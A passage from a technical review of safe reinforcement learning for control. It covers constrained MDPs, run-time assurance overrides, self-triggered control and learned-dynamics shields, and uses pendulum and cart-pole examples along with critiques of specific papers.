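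*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions. One version corrects the policy's parameters after each update, and the other adds a safety layer that corrects each action. The safety layer resembles a shield, but the condition it enforces comes from a limit on expected cost.

### Limits on bad runs

The two-policy example shows a problem with limiting average cost, but a CMDP can limit other quantities. *TRC* (2023) limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. Over the worst 5 per cent of runs, the average is 2 for the grazing policy and 40 for the crashing policy, so a limit of 10 would exclude only the crashing policy.

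The variance also separates the two. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes its name from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance that a cost with variance σ² exceeds its average by a or more:

P(total cost ≥ average + a) ≤ σ²/(σ² + a²)

For the grazing policy σ² is zero, so the inequality rules out runs with three or more unsafe steps, whereas Markov's inequality would allow up to two-thirds of runs to have that many. For the crashing policy σ² is 396, and the inequality bounds the probability of three or more unsafe steps at 99.7 per cent, although the true probability is 1 per cent. A limit based on this inequality can therefore reject policies whose bad runs are rare enough to be acceptable.

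A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation directly. In an example by Paternain and colleagues, an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability, and learned to take the longer route over a safe bridge. The constraint alone would still have allowed the agent to cross the unsafe bridge in one run out of 100.

Some methods limit the cost in each state. Chow and colleagues tested earlier methods of this kind, which replace the limit on the whole run with a cautious condition on every step. The resulting policies were safe but earned little more reward than the cautious policy they started from. A per-state limit can also be impossible to meet. If a gust of wind has made the pendulum's fall unavoidable, no policy has a low expected cost from that state. The designer can impose the limit only in states where some policy can meet it. For a strict limit, these are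 the recoverable states.

State augmentation can apply the cost limit to every run. The designer adds the remaining budget to the state, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and requires the budget never to fall below zero. With a budget of 2, the grazing policy qualifies and the crashing policy breaks the rule at its third unsafe step. A budget of zero forbids any violation. Because the remaining budget is part of the state, the policy can take fewer risks as it runs out. But if training enforces the rule with a large penalty for exceeding the budget, it faces the same difficulty as the learned switch of Miller and colleagues, where rewards and penalties differed by orders of magnitude.

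*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies augmentation to a chance constraint. The budget is the probability of a violation that the agent may still risk. The method first calculates β for each state. This is an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as it can from there. A shield then lets the agent take an action only if every possible next state can be given a budget of at least its own β without raising the expected budget.

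Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 per cent. An action leads to a harmless state with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a risky state where β is 5 per cent. The risky state needs a budget of 5 per cent, which uses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points of the total. That leaves 0.5 points, so the harmless state can have a budget of at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 per cent. The shield allows the action and stores the budget of the state that the agent reaches. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the initial budget is an upper limit on the probability of reaching one. Chow and colleagues make the same argument with a cost instead of a probability.

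The limit applies from the first step of learning, because the shield checks every choice before the agent acts. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues contrast this with Lagrangian methods, which they say cannot provably guarantee safety at any time. If the initial budget is zero, the shield allows an action only when every possible next state has β = 0. This is the Simplex test, with the states where β = 0 as the recoverable region. Like Simplex, the shield needs a model of the dynamics that matter for safety, which here comes from data.

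### Training without a plant model or a backup

Lagrangian training and CPO need only an environment to train in and a signal that shows when a violation occurs. They don't require a plant model, a backup controller or a description of the safe states. Stooke and colleagues trained a 12-jointed, four-legged robot that detected hazards only through a coarse distance sensor. The humanoid of Achiam and colleagues has 102 state variables and ten actions, whereas the cart-pole whose recovery region Bastani verified has four state variables and one action. For machines as complex as the humanoid, a backup with a proven recovery region may not exist.

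The trained policy also runs on its own, so the controller doesn't have to compute a prediction within 50 milliseconds and no override interrupts the task. The drawback is that violations occur during training. They are harmless in a simulator, but a policy trained there meets its limit only for the simulated plant. A real machine with more friction or a slower motor could have a higher expected cost.

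Chow and colleagues' method is a partial exception, because it requires a baseline policy within the cost limit. They suggest one that minimises the cost and ignores the task. This policy resembles a backup that only brakes, but it supplies the first budget and never takes over while the machine runs.

*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) combines the two approaches. It limits the expected violation of a Lyapunov condition during training, then corrects each action at run time to satisfy the condition. The correction requires a model of the robot, so the design loses the main practical advantage of a CMDP but checks every action.

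## An override for a controller that chooses when to act: the rule and its proofs

Constrained training limits an expected cost. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon and colleagues claim that their RTA layer gives a strictly stronger guarantee because it checks every action before the motor applies it. The layer's task is also harder than in the designs so far, because the policy chooses both a torque and how long the motor holds it, from 0.05 to 0.4 seconds, and the monitor can't intervene until the hold ends. If the motor is off for 0.4 seconds, a lean can grow by a factor of 4.7.

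The policy is a learned version of self-triggered control, in which the controller decides at each update when the next one will take place.

### Scheduling the next update

Many controllers exchange data with their sensors and motors over a shared network, where every update uses bandwidth and energy. A fixed update rate has to be fast enough for the most demanding state. With the LQR gain K, the pendulum needs an update at least every 0.249 seconds, because that is the longest gap allowed when the rod is rotating through upright. Other states allow longer gaps, such as when the pendulum leans 0.1 rad and is returning at 0.38 rad/s. The LQR applies no torque in that state, and with the motor off the pendulum almost comes to rest at upright. V stays below its starting value for about 0.8 seconds.

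In event-triggered control, the sensor monitors the state and sends data only when some condition fails. Self-triggered control uses a model to predict when the condition will fail and uses that prediction to schedule the next update, so the sensor does not have to monitor the state in between. *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism* (2025) applies self-triggered control to a learned controller with a built-in safety constraint, and computes each update time from the latest sample.

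Gleizer, Madnani and Mazo (2021), in *Self-Triggered Control for Near-Maximal Average Inter-Sample Time*, explain that the condition is often a substitute for a requirement on a Lyapunov function, such as

dV/dt ≤ −aV, with a > 0

The rule requires V to keep falling. If it only kept V from exceeding its starting value, the controller could wait the full 0.249 seconds every time while the pendulum rotated through upright and never settled.

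For a linear plant and a quadratic condition, the time until the condition fails does not depend on the size of the state. Doubling the angle and the angular velocity doubles the whole trajectory, so both sides of the condition grow by the same factor. The controller can therefore wait 0.8 seconds whether the returning pendulum starts at 0.1 rad or 0.01 rad.

Most self-triggered controllers update at the last moment the condition allows. Gleizer and colleagues call this greedy, because a long wait now may leave the plant in a state that needs several quick updates. For example, one wait of 0.40 seconds followed by three of 0.05 seconds averages about 0.14 seconds, so the controller updates more often than if it waited 0.20 seconds every time. Gleizer and colleagues treat the last permitted moment as a deadline and also allow earlier updates, which preserve the performance guarantee.

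To find the best strategy, they group the states by the next few deadlines that the greedy rule would produce, which gives a finite model of the plant. They then solve a game on this model, in which the controller picks a wait no longer than the deadline and an opponent picks which of the possible groups the plant enters next. The controller's best strategy maximises the long-run average wait, and the value of the game is a lower bound on the average the real plant can achieve. Haroon and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to raise the same average, which they call the mean inter-sample interval (MSI).

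### Torque and timing in one action

Doctors make a similar choice when they set a treatment and the date of the next appointment. Zhou, Huang and colleagues use this example in *Timing as an Action* to introduce reinforcement learning problems in which observations are expensive. They point out that one could simply make the delay part of the action.

Haroon and colleagues do this on the pendulum, where the policy chooses one of 21 torques and one of eight holds, for 168 possible actions. They train it mainly with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each action on a finite list. The list has 328 actions for the cart-pole and 792 for a planar quadrotor, which moves only in a vertical plane. It would have 5,000 for a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, so they switch to soft actor-critic (SAC) and let the policy choose any value within the limits.

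With continuous values, the designer has to keep the hold in range. The policy in *A Lifting Approach to Learning-Based Self-Triggered Control with Gaussian Processes* (2022) has one part for the input and one for the hold, which it computes as

τ = (τ_max + τ_min)/2 + (τ_max − τ_min)/2 × σ

where σ is the network's output squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. With the pendulum's limits, τ is 0.225 + 0.175σ, so it stays between 0.05 and 0.40 seconds whatever the network computes. A positive minimum is important because otherwise the policy could request updates faster than the hardware can carry them out.

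The right torque depends on how long the motor holds it. When a pendulum is at rest at 0.06 rad, V is 0.061 and the LQR commands −0.66 N m. In the linear model, holding this torque for 0.4 seconds raises V to 0.60. A torque of −0.4 N m, slightly more than the 0.3 N m that balances gravity, reduces V to 0.006 over the same time. A policy that chooses the torque and hold time together can learn to use the smaller torque.

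### The reward

The reward for each step has a stability term, a communication term and two penalties. The stability term is

1 − V(next state)/V_scale

where V is the same function x'Px as before. On the pendulum V_scale is 8.99, which is the average of the two diagonal entries of P. The communication term encourages long holds, with a weight w_c. One penalty applies when the RTA layer overrides the policy, and the other when the state leaves the bounds that end the episode. If the backup takes over and the state still leaves the bounds, the policy receives both.

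Haroon and colleagues use this formula for all four plants. P comes from each plant's Riccati equation, so the designer doesn't need to invent a stability reward for each one. They try values of w_c from 0.25 to 16 on the three simpler plants, and up to 64 on the three-dimensional quadrotor. In a variant, the policy receives w_c as an extra input and trains on a range of values, so one network can cover different trade-offs between stability and communication.

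The stability term changes little near upright. At rest at the angle limit of 0.15 rad, V is 0.383 and the term is 0.96, compared with 1 when the pendulum is exactly upright. Haroon and colleagues note that on the cart-pole, where V_scale is 56.6, the term stays close to 1 throughout training, and the communication term accounts for most of the difference in reward between actions, even at small weights. The reward therefore only weakly favors one safe state over another. The penalties, which depend on the override rule and the bounds, are stronger deterrents.

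### The override rule

At each update on the pendulum, the RTA layer works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a torque u and a hold τ.
2. The monitor predicts the angle at the end of the hold.
3. If the predicted angle is within 0.15 rad of upright, the motor applies u for τ seconds.
4. Otherwise, the layer replaces u with the LQR command, clipped to 2 N m in either direction, and shortens the hold to 0.05 seconds.

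The layer shortens the hold because the backup's proof applies at 0.05 seconds, whereas the same gain is unstable at 0.25.

The prediction is a second-order approximation. It assumes that the angular acceleration keeps its initial value throughout the hold:

predicted angle = θ + ωτ + ½(15θ + 3u)τ²

The monitor computes this with only a few multiplications. It predicts the angle but not the angular velocity, because the test uses only the angle.

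The other plants have similar tests. The cart-pole's threshold is 12°, and the backup also takes over if the cart is at least 1.92 m from the centre. The planar quadrotor's threshold is 9.6°, with an additional limit of 2.0 m on horizontal and vertical position. Cart-pole episodes also end at 12°, so any overshoot past the threshold counts as a failure, whereas pendulum episodes continue to 60°.

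The approximation is accurate for short holds but not for long ones, because it ignores the increase in the pendulum's acceleration as the lean grows. The table compares the predicted angle with the exact solution of the linear model. Each pair of numbers gives the approximate and then the exact contribution to the final angle from one radian of initial lean, one radian per second of initial speed, or one newton-metre of torque.

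| Hold (s) | Per radian of lean | Per rad/s of speed | Per N m of torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.019, 1.019 | 0.050, 0.050 | 0.004, 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 1.300, 1.315 | 0.200, 0.221 | 0.060, 0.063 |
| 0.40 | 2.200, 2.460 | 0.400, 0.580 | 0.240, 0.292 |

At 0.05 seconds the two agree to three decimal places, but at 0.4 seconds the approximation captures only about two-thirds of the effect of the initial speed. Suppose a pendulum starts upright with an outward speed of 0.3 rad/s, and the policy proposes zero torque for 0.4 seconds. The monitor predicts 0.12 rad and accepts the proposal. The pendulum actually reaches 0.174 rad, beyond the limit, and is moving outward at 0.74 rad/s. Full opposite torque can still stop it, but only at about 0.28 rad. Haroon and colleagues start their episodes from a range that includes this initial state.

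The exact linear prediction would have rejected this action. It uses the same formula with different coefficients, which the designer can compute in advance for each of the eight holds, so the test would take no longer.

### What the propositions prove

By Proposition 1, holding the backup's LQR command for the shortest interval never raises V in the linear model if and only if P − M'PM is positive semidefinite. The proof is the calculation from the first section. Haroon and colleagues checked the condition numerically on each plant and found that the smallest eigenvalue of P − M'PM is 0.063 for the pendulum, 0.040 for the cart-pole and 0.046 for the planar quadrotor.

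The three-dimensional quadrotor fails the condition because its backup is stable only for holds of up to about 0.037 seconds, and the shortest hold is 0.04 seconds. At 0.04 seconds, the largest eigenvalue of M has a magnitude of 1.19, so an error in that mode grows nearly sixfold over ten updates. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that the override has no certificate on this plant. They suggest restoring the certificate by shortening the minimum hold or designing the LQR for the 0.04-second interval.

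Proposition 2 covers longer holds. For every state other than upright rest, there is a positive time τ* such that if the motor holds the LQR command for less than τ*, V ends lower than it started. When the hold begins, the command matches the current state, so the time derivative of V is the same as under continuous feedback, which is strictly negative. This derivative is continuous in time, so V must stay below its starting value for at least a short time after the hold begins.

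The proposition does not give the length of τ*. Haroon and colleagues also prove that a single positive limit works for all states whose V lies between two positive bounds. The bounds are unnecessary in the linear model because τ* does not depend on the size of the state. Gleizer and colleagues observe the same about their deadlines. For the pendulum, holds of up to 0.249 seconds work for every state. From rest, τ* is about 0.26 seconds.

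Haroon and colleagues offer Proposition 2 as a formal basis for the upper limit on the intervals that their policies reach. But the proposition covers only the LQR's torque, and the policy can choose a different one. For the pendulum at rest at 0.06 rad, the LQR's limit τ* is 0.26 seconds, yet holding −0.4 N m for 0.4 seconds lowers V. They also write that the learned policy is stable because it keeps each hold within the local limit. But its average hold on the pendulum is 0.397 seconds, so it nearly always chooses the maximum of 0.4, well beyond the LQR's limit from rest. The policy's stability must therefore come more from its choice of torque than from its choice of timing.

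### From the linear model to the real equations

Both propositions use the linear model. A corollary deals with the nonlinear plant, but only under continuous feedback. Let δ(x) be the difference between the true rate of change of the state and the one in the linear model. Near upright, δ is small compared with x, and there is a constant L such that |δ(x)| ≤ L|x|², where |x| is the length of the state vector. Adding this error to the linear model's rate, dV/dt = −x'(Q + K'RK)x, gives

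dV/dt ≤ −q|x|² + 2pL|x|³

where q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q + K'RK and p is the largest eigenvalue of P. The first term is the decrease in the linear model, and the second is the most that the error could add. For small |x| the first term is larger, so V falls whenever |x| is below

r* = q/(2pL)

For the pendulum, q = 1.548, p = 17.81 and L = 0.374, so r* = 0.116. At zero angular velocity, this is an angle of 6.7°, about three-quarters of the override threshold. The radius is 0.009 for the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, or about half a degree of tilt when every other variable is zero. Their override thresholds are 12° and 9.6°, so these plants spend most of their time outside the radius. Haroon and colleagues attribute the small values to the crude bound on δ and say the true stable region is much larger.

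They conclude that upright is asymptotically stable inside the ball |x| < r*, so a plant that starts there returns to rest. The inequality doesn't quite prove this, because V falls only as long as the state is in the ball, and the state can leave it. A pendulum released from rest at 0.11 rad soon moves inward at about 0.17 rad/s, and its state vector then has a length of 0.19. To stay in the ball, the pendulum has to start in an ellipse of constant V that fits inside. The largest is V ≤ 0.0023, which includes a resting pendulum only up to 0.012 rad, or 0.7°. This gap in the proof has no practical effect for the pendulum, because gravity pulls slightly less than the linear model predicts. On the other two plants, it shrinks a certified region that was already very small.

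The corollary also assumes that the command changes continuously, while the real backup holds each command for 0.05 seconds. Neither result alone therefore covers the nonlinear plant under the real backup. The approach also requires a known equilibrium at which to linearise the plant, so Haroon and colleagues exclude tracking, navigation and manipulation.

### V certifies the backup, and the monitor tests the angle

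The paper's abstract states that the RTA layer uses a one-step-ahead Lyapunov prediction to decide when to override the policy, but the published rule predicts an angle and compares it with 0.15 rad. The Lyapunov function V is used in the reward and in the proof about the backup, but not in the decision to override.

The Simplex proof relies on a single ellipse for both the monitor's test and the backup's guarantee. Here the monitor accepts any state with a small predicted angle, but the backup's proof applies only where the LQR command is within the motor's range. The monitor accepts many states that the proof doesn't cover. At 0.15 rad, the angle alone contributes 1.64 N m to the command, so an outward speed above 0.13 rad/s saturates the motor.

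Haroon and colleagues define a hard violation as a step on which the angle exceeds the threshold, and say that their design has none "by construction". In Remark 1, they concede part of the problem with this claim. Because V combines angle and speed, it can fall while the angle grows, so Proposition 1 does not imply that the angle stays below the threshold.

The size of this effect depends on whether the motor saturates. If the backup takes over at 0.15 rad and its command is just within the motor's range, the outward speed is at most 0.126 rad/s. By the next update, the pendulum is at 0.152 rad and already returning. The excess of 0.002 rad is harmless, and a slightly lower threshold would compensate for it. The problem raised in the remark is serious only when the pendulum arrives too fast for the motor, which the test does not prevent.

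The test also checks only the end of the hold. Suppose the pendulum starts at 0.12 rad with an outward speed of 0.4 rad/s, and the policy proposes −1.4 N m for 0.4 seconds. The monitor predicts a final angle of 0.088 rad and accepts. The pendulum ends the hold at 0.12 rad, but it reaches 0.158 rad on the way. The backup would have kept it below 0.14 rad. Checking the predicted angle at several moments during the hold would catch most such cases with little extra computation.

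### An accepted push that ends in a fall

The following counterexample is a new calculation from the pendulum's equations and not a result that Haroon and colleagues report. The pendulum starts at rest and exactly upright. The policy proposes the full torque of +2 N m for 0.2 seconds. The predicted angle is

½ × 3 × 2 × 0.2² = 0.12 rad

This is below 0.15, so the monitor accepts. When the hold ends, the pendulum leans by 0.126 rad and is moving outward at 1.32 rad/s. No torque the policy could now propose would pass the test, so the backup takes over. The LQR formula gives −5.2 N m, but the motor supplies only −2 N m.

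To find out whether −2 N m is enough, note that the pendulum's equation is then dω/dt = 15 sin θ − 6. Along any path with this torque, the quantity

ω²/2 + 15 cos θ + 6θ

stays constant. Beyond 0.41 rad, gravity is stronger than the motor, so the pendulum has to stop before it gets there. At 0.41 rad, 15 cos θ + 6θ equals 16.217. At 0.126 rad it equals 15.638. The motor can therefore stop the pendulum only if ω²/2 is less than the difference of 0.579, which means a speed below 1.08 rad/s. At 1.32 rad/s, the pendulum passes 0.41 rad with about 0.77 rad/s left. It reaches 60° roughly one second after the start, and the backup applies full torque all the way from 0.126 rad.

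The table shows the state after pushes of different lengths. The fourth and fifth columns give the highest outward speed that full opposite torque could stop before each angle.

| Push (s) | Angle (rad) | Speed (rad/s) | Stoppable before 0.15 rad | Stoppable before 0.41 rad | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.30 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 0.105 |
| 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.62 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 0.515 |
| 0.15 | 0.069 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
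| 0.20 | 0.126 | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.08 | 3.17 |

After 0.15 seconds the pendulum is still at less than half the permitted angle, but it is moving too fast to stay within the limit. Even if the motor reverses at once and stays at full torque, the pendulum swings out to about 0.18 rad before it returns. After 0.2 seconds it is certain to fall.

The test fails because it ignores speed, not because the hold is long or the second-order formula is inaccurate. Four consecutive pushes of +2 N m, each lasting 0.05 seconds, lead to the same state, and the monitor accepts all four. The highest angle it predicts is 0.126 rad. The exact prediction for the single long push is also 0.126 rad.

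A test on V would have stopped the 0.2-second push. The LQR command stays within the motor's range where V is at most 0.463, and the push would have raised V to 3.17. With short pushes, the test would accept the first and reject the second, which would raise V to 0.515. At that point the pendulum leans by less than half a degree and the backup can easily recover it.

Haroon and colleagues report no such failure from their trained policies under the override. The reward discourages falls, since each brings a penalty for the override and another for ending the episode. During training, however, DQN still explores by taking 5 per cent of its actions at random. Over a million steps, this amounts to about 600 random choices of full torque for 0.2 seconds in one direction or the other. Any of these made near upright rest would have caused the pendulum to fall.

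Miller and colleagues warn that existing RTA designs can, in principle, lead to safety violations, and the counterexample is a clear case. It also weakens the main reason for having an RTA layer, which is to keep the safety argument from depending on the policy. Under the angle test, the pendulum stays up only if the policy has learned not to push too hard. A newly initialised network, or one damaged by a software fault, could make the pendulum fall without proposing any action that the monitor rejects.

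### The cost of a stricter test

Replacing the angle test with a limit on V is simple to program, since the monitor only has to predict the angular velocity as well as the angle. The limit would still allow some long holds. Even the strict limit of V ≤ 0.072, which also keeps the angle within 0.15 rad, would allow the torque of −0.4 N m for 0.4 seconds, which takes the resting pendulum from V = 0.061 to 0.006.

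But long holds leave much less room for errors in the model. An unmodelled torque of 0.1 N m, such as friction might produce, can add at most 0.016 to √V during a 0.05-second hold, but up to 0.28 during a 0.4-second hold. The boundary of the strict ellipse is at √V = 0.27, so the torque could carry the pendulum from exactly upright out of the ellipse in a single 0.4-second hold. Whatever margin it uses, the monitor cannot accept a hold that long in the strict ellipse and guarantee that the pendulum ends inside it. In the larger ellipse, where √V is at most 0.68, the monitor could still accept a 0.4-second hold if it predicted a final V of no more than about 0.16. The larger ellipse prevents a fall but permits angles of up to 0.38 rad.

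Simulating the backup after the proposed hold, as in model predictive shielding, would also have exposed the push, because the simulated pendulum would pass 0.41 rad even under full opposite torque. But an error in the measured state would still grow during the hold. If the measured speed is off by 0.05 rad/s, the predicted angle is off by 0.0025 rad after 0.05 seconds and by 0.029 rad after 0.4 seconds, which is about a fifth of the permitted angle.

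## Shields that must learn the dynamics

Every safety test so far has needed a model of the plant, which for the pendulum came from known equations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) also assumes known, deterministic dynamics. If a shield has to estimate the dynamics from data, its predictions have errors of unknown size. The guarantee then holds only with some probability, or it depends on an error bound that also comes from data.

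### A model with its own error estimate

Working with Francesco Belardinelli, Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, extended model predictive shielding to unknown dynamics. A Gaussian process (GP) fits a function to data and gives a standard deviation σ with each prediction μ. Close to the data σ is small, and it grows with distance. For a single exact measurement at distance d, the kind of GP that Goodall uses gives

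σ = α√(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

where ℓ is the distance over which the function typically changes and α is the value of σ far from all data. Half of ℓ away from the measurement, σ is already 47 per cent of α. The shield uses one GP for each state variable to predict how much that variable changes in the next step.

Since σ is only an estimate, Goodall relies on an existing theorem that bounds the true error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function f satisfies

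|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x), with β = B + 4s√(τ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

for all x at once. Here s measures the noise, τ measures how much the data could reveal about f, and B limits how complicated f can be. The designer has to assume a value for B. Data can't supply it, because a function that looks smooth at every measured point may still jump between two of them.

### The recovery rollout

The shield checks each proposed action as follows:

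1. From the measured state, the GPs predict a normal distribution for the state after the policy's action.
2. The shield carries this distribution forward through up to N steps of an LQR backup. After each step, it replaces the exact distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance.
3. Around each mean, it computes an ellipsoid that extends z standard deviations. For a tolerance ε of 1 in 10,000 per check, z is 3.72.
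4. The policy acts if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in a set that the backup never leaves.

In the earlier example, the pendulum starts from rest at 0.05 rad and gets a push of 2 N m. With an exact model, three backup steps return it to the ellipse V ≤ 0.072, where √V is at most 0.268. If a learned model predicts the speed with a standard deviation of 0.01 rad/s per step, the uncertainty ellipsoid around the predicted state adds up to about 0.05 to √V. After three steps the predicted √V is 0.259, so part of the ellipsoid lies outside the ellipse. After a fourth step the predicted √V is 0.208, and the whole ellipsoid fits inside.

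The ellipsoids stop growing because the LQR keeps correcting the errors. But if the standard deviation is above 0.05 rad/s, the ellipsoid at the end of a long recovery is larger than the verified set even when centred on upright, so the policy never gets to act.

### What the theorem gives

Suppose a run starts in the backup's invariant set and each check is wrong with probability at most ε. The probability that at least one check is wrong is at most the sum of ε over the run's steps. For a 200-step cart-pole run with ε = 10⁻⁴, the sum is 0.02, which gives the stated safety probability of 0.98. (Goodall's results table gives ε as 10⁻⁵, but that would imply 0.998.) The safety guarantee itself holds with probability 1 − δ, because the GPs may be badly calibrated.

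But the proof has a gap. Each ellipsoid bounds the error at one moment, while a recovery is safe only if it stays within every limit at every moment. The cart-pole has four limits, two on position and two on angle. Over 20 predicted states, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for each limit and state adds up to 0.008 per check, and 200 such checks add up to more than 1. The true risk is probably much smaller, since most predicted states are far from any limit, but the argument doesn't establish 0.98. The shield also sets the width of the ellipsoids with z instead of β, so it relies on the GPs' own σ being right.

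Another assumption is that the predicted distributions are close to normal. Goodall tested this with 5,000 samples per step, and most cart-pole predictions passed. On the tasks with obstacles, every prediction from the twelfth step onwards failed the test for symmetry, although the asymmetry was small. Even a pass is weak evidence about an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because 5,000 samples would contain an average of only 0.5 such events.

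The method also requires more knowledge of the dynamics than its name suggests. Goodall assumes that a backup and its invariant set are available, and computed both from the cart-pole's equations. The GPs remove the need for an accurate model away from the equilibrium, where the policy explores.

### The comparison

Goodall compared the shield with MPS, DMPS, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and a Lagrangian version of the learning algorithm PPO, running each method with five random seeds. Each cell gives the average return and then the safety probability at the end of training.

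| Task | GP shield | MPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Stated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 200.0, 1.000 | 200.0, 1.000 | 200.0, 1.000 | 188.0, 0.910 | 0.98 |
| Cart-pole, travelling | 30.7, 1.000 | 43.2, 1.000 | 152.0, 0.980 | 171.0, 0.811 | 0.98 |
| Mountain car | 91.3, 1.000 | 85.1, 1.000 | −30.4, 0.995 | 73.2, 0.884 | 0.90 |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9, 1.000 | −1.8, 1.000 | 15.3, 0.939 | 34.2, 0.000 | 0.98 |
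| Hopper | 1,000, 1.000 | 1,000, 1.000 | 1,005, 0.976 | 624, 0.000 | 0.90 |

The comparison was uneven. MPS and DMPS had the exact dynamics, and Goodall switched off noise and disturbances for them. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had neither a model nor a backup. Among the methods that were always safe, the GP shield had the highest return on seven of the ten tasks, including two ties. But on the travelling cart-pole, its return was a fifth of CPO's.

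PPO-Lagrangian's worst results are failures of training. It broke the safety rule in every run of the second obstacle task, even though its limit on expected cost was 0.01. A policy that met this limit would have done much better, so these results are weak evidence of how much protection a CMDP constraint gives when training succeeds.

The shield's perfect scores apply only after the GPs have become accurate. Training starts with random actions, and Goodall reports violations early on. The policy then trains without the shield inside the GP models, in runs of 16 steps, and receives no further reward in a run once it enters an unsafe state. Even so, at the end of training it still commits violations when it runs without the shield.

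Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables and three motors. It earns 1 point for each step it stays upright and a bonus for moving forward. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the return of 1,000 is what the LQR backup earns by standing still. The verified set was too small for the policy to leave and re-enter. Goodall also did not prove that the backup never leaves this set. He tested each candidate size with 256 simulated runs, and even if none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

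Computation time is another obstacle. Goodall reports that a 20-step check on the cart-pole took 1.65 seconds with 1,000 data points, which is 33 times the pendulum's update interval. Checking 5,000 random samples took 35.6 seconds, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would require about 46,000 samples.

### Control barrier functions

RAMPS, the method that Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, is much faster because it uses one linear model for the whole state space:

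z(next) = Az + Bu + c + w

The algorithm fits A, B and c to data. The error w is unknown, but none of its entries may exceed ε. If the plant is strongly nonlinear, a neural network first converts the state into a longer list of features whose dynamics are closer to linear. This is called a Koopman model. For the pendulum, sin θ would be a useful feature, since the equation of motion is linear in sin θ and u.

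RAMPS keeps the plant safe with a control barrier function. Like the function h in the docking filters, it is zero or positive exactly in the safe set. In addition, every safe state must have some permitted input with

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is zero at zero and strictly increasing. The plant may approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall at all. For a controller that updates at intervals, the condition becomes

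h(next) ≥ λh(now), with λ between 0 and 1

With λ = 0.9, a step may use up at most a tenth of the remaining margin. When the pendulum leans outward, the margin is h = 0.15 − θ, and the condition limits the outward speed to about 2h rad/s. This limit tightens as the margin shrinks, much as the docking limit tightens near the target. Of the four pushes that topple the pendulum under an angle test, the condition would accept the first and reject the second.

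### Inputs that act late

This h is not a true control barrier function. If the pendulum is at 0.15 rad and moving outward, no torque can immediately stop the angle from rising, because torque changes the speed first. One newton-metre applied for 0.05 seconds has moved the angle only 0.004 rad by the next update and 0.011 rad by the one after. Ambadkar and colleagues give the same example with a simpler approximation, in which the torque has no effect on the angle at the next update. They call the number of steps before an input affects a constraint the constraint's relative degree, which is two here.

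A one-step test can therefore accept an action that leaves no acceptable action at the next update. Suppose the pendulum is upright and moving outward at 0.14 rad/s, and the policy proposes the full 2 N m outward. The margin h falls from 0.150 to 0.135, just within the limit for λ = 0.9, so the test accepts the action and the speed rises to 0.44 rad/s. At the next update h must stay above 0.122, but even full inward torque leaves it at 0.120. The pendulum can still recover, but no action satisfies the filter's condition.

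RAMPS avoids this by planning several inputs together. For each step j of the plan, starting from the first that the input can influence, it requires

h(predicted state at step j) ≥ λʲh(now) + Eⱼ

where Eⱼ is the most by which model errors of size ε could reduce h over j steps. With two steps, the plan would have to keep h at 0.1215 or more even without a margin for error, so the shield would reduce the outward push.

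A longer plan gives earlier warning but needs a larger margin. On the pendulum, Eⱼ is about 6ε after five steps and 141ε after 20. With ε = 0.005, the margin takes up 0.03 rad of the permitted 0.15 rad after five steps and would exceed the whole range after 20. Errors build up faster than in Goodall's rollout because the plan is a fixed list of inputs, with no feedback to correct the errors. RAMPS plans at most five steps ahead.

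All these conditions are linear in the planned inputs, so a standard solver can quickly find the plan whose first input is closest to the policy's action. The shield applies that first input and plans again at the next step. It uses the longest horizon for which a plan exists and switches to a backup if no plan exists at any horizon.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe if every error is at most ε and a plan exists at every step. Model predictive shielding meets the second condition by requiring each simulated recovery to end in a verified set. RAMPS has no such set, so a plan at one step does not guarantee a plan at the next. In the experiments a plan existed in over 98 per cent of steps, but the theorem requires one at every step. A 2 per cent failure rate would leave 20 steps of a 1,000-step run without a plan.

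### What a held-out error bound proves

The other condition concerns ε, which RAMPS estimates from held-out data that the model did not train on. Ambadkar and colleagues describe ε as the largest error in this data in one passage, and recommend the 99th percentile in another. If ε is the q-th quantile of N independent errors, they prove that a new error exceeds it with probability at most

δ = 1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 × 2^(1/3) × N^(2/3))

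so the plant stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − Kδ, provided that plans exist.

For the 99th percentile, δ is above 0.01 however much data there is, so the bound gives no guarantee for runs of 100 steps or more. With 10,000 held-out errors, δ is 0.047 and the bound gives no guarantee beyond 21 steps.

Setting ε to the largest of the N held-out errors gives a much better result with a simpler argument. If a new error comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, each of the N + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds ε with probability 1/(N + 1). With 100,000 held-out errors, the chance of exceeding ε at any point in a 1,000-step run is at most 1 per cent.

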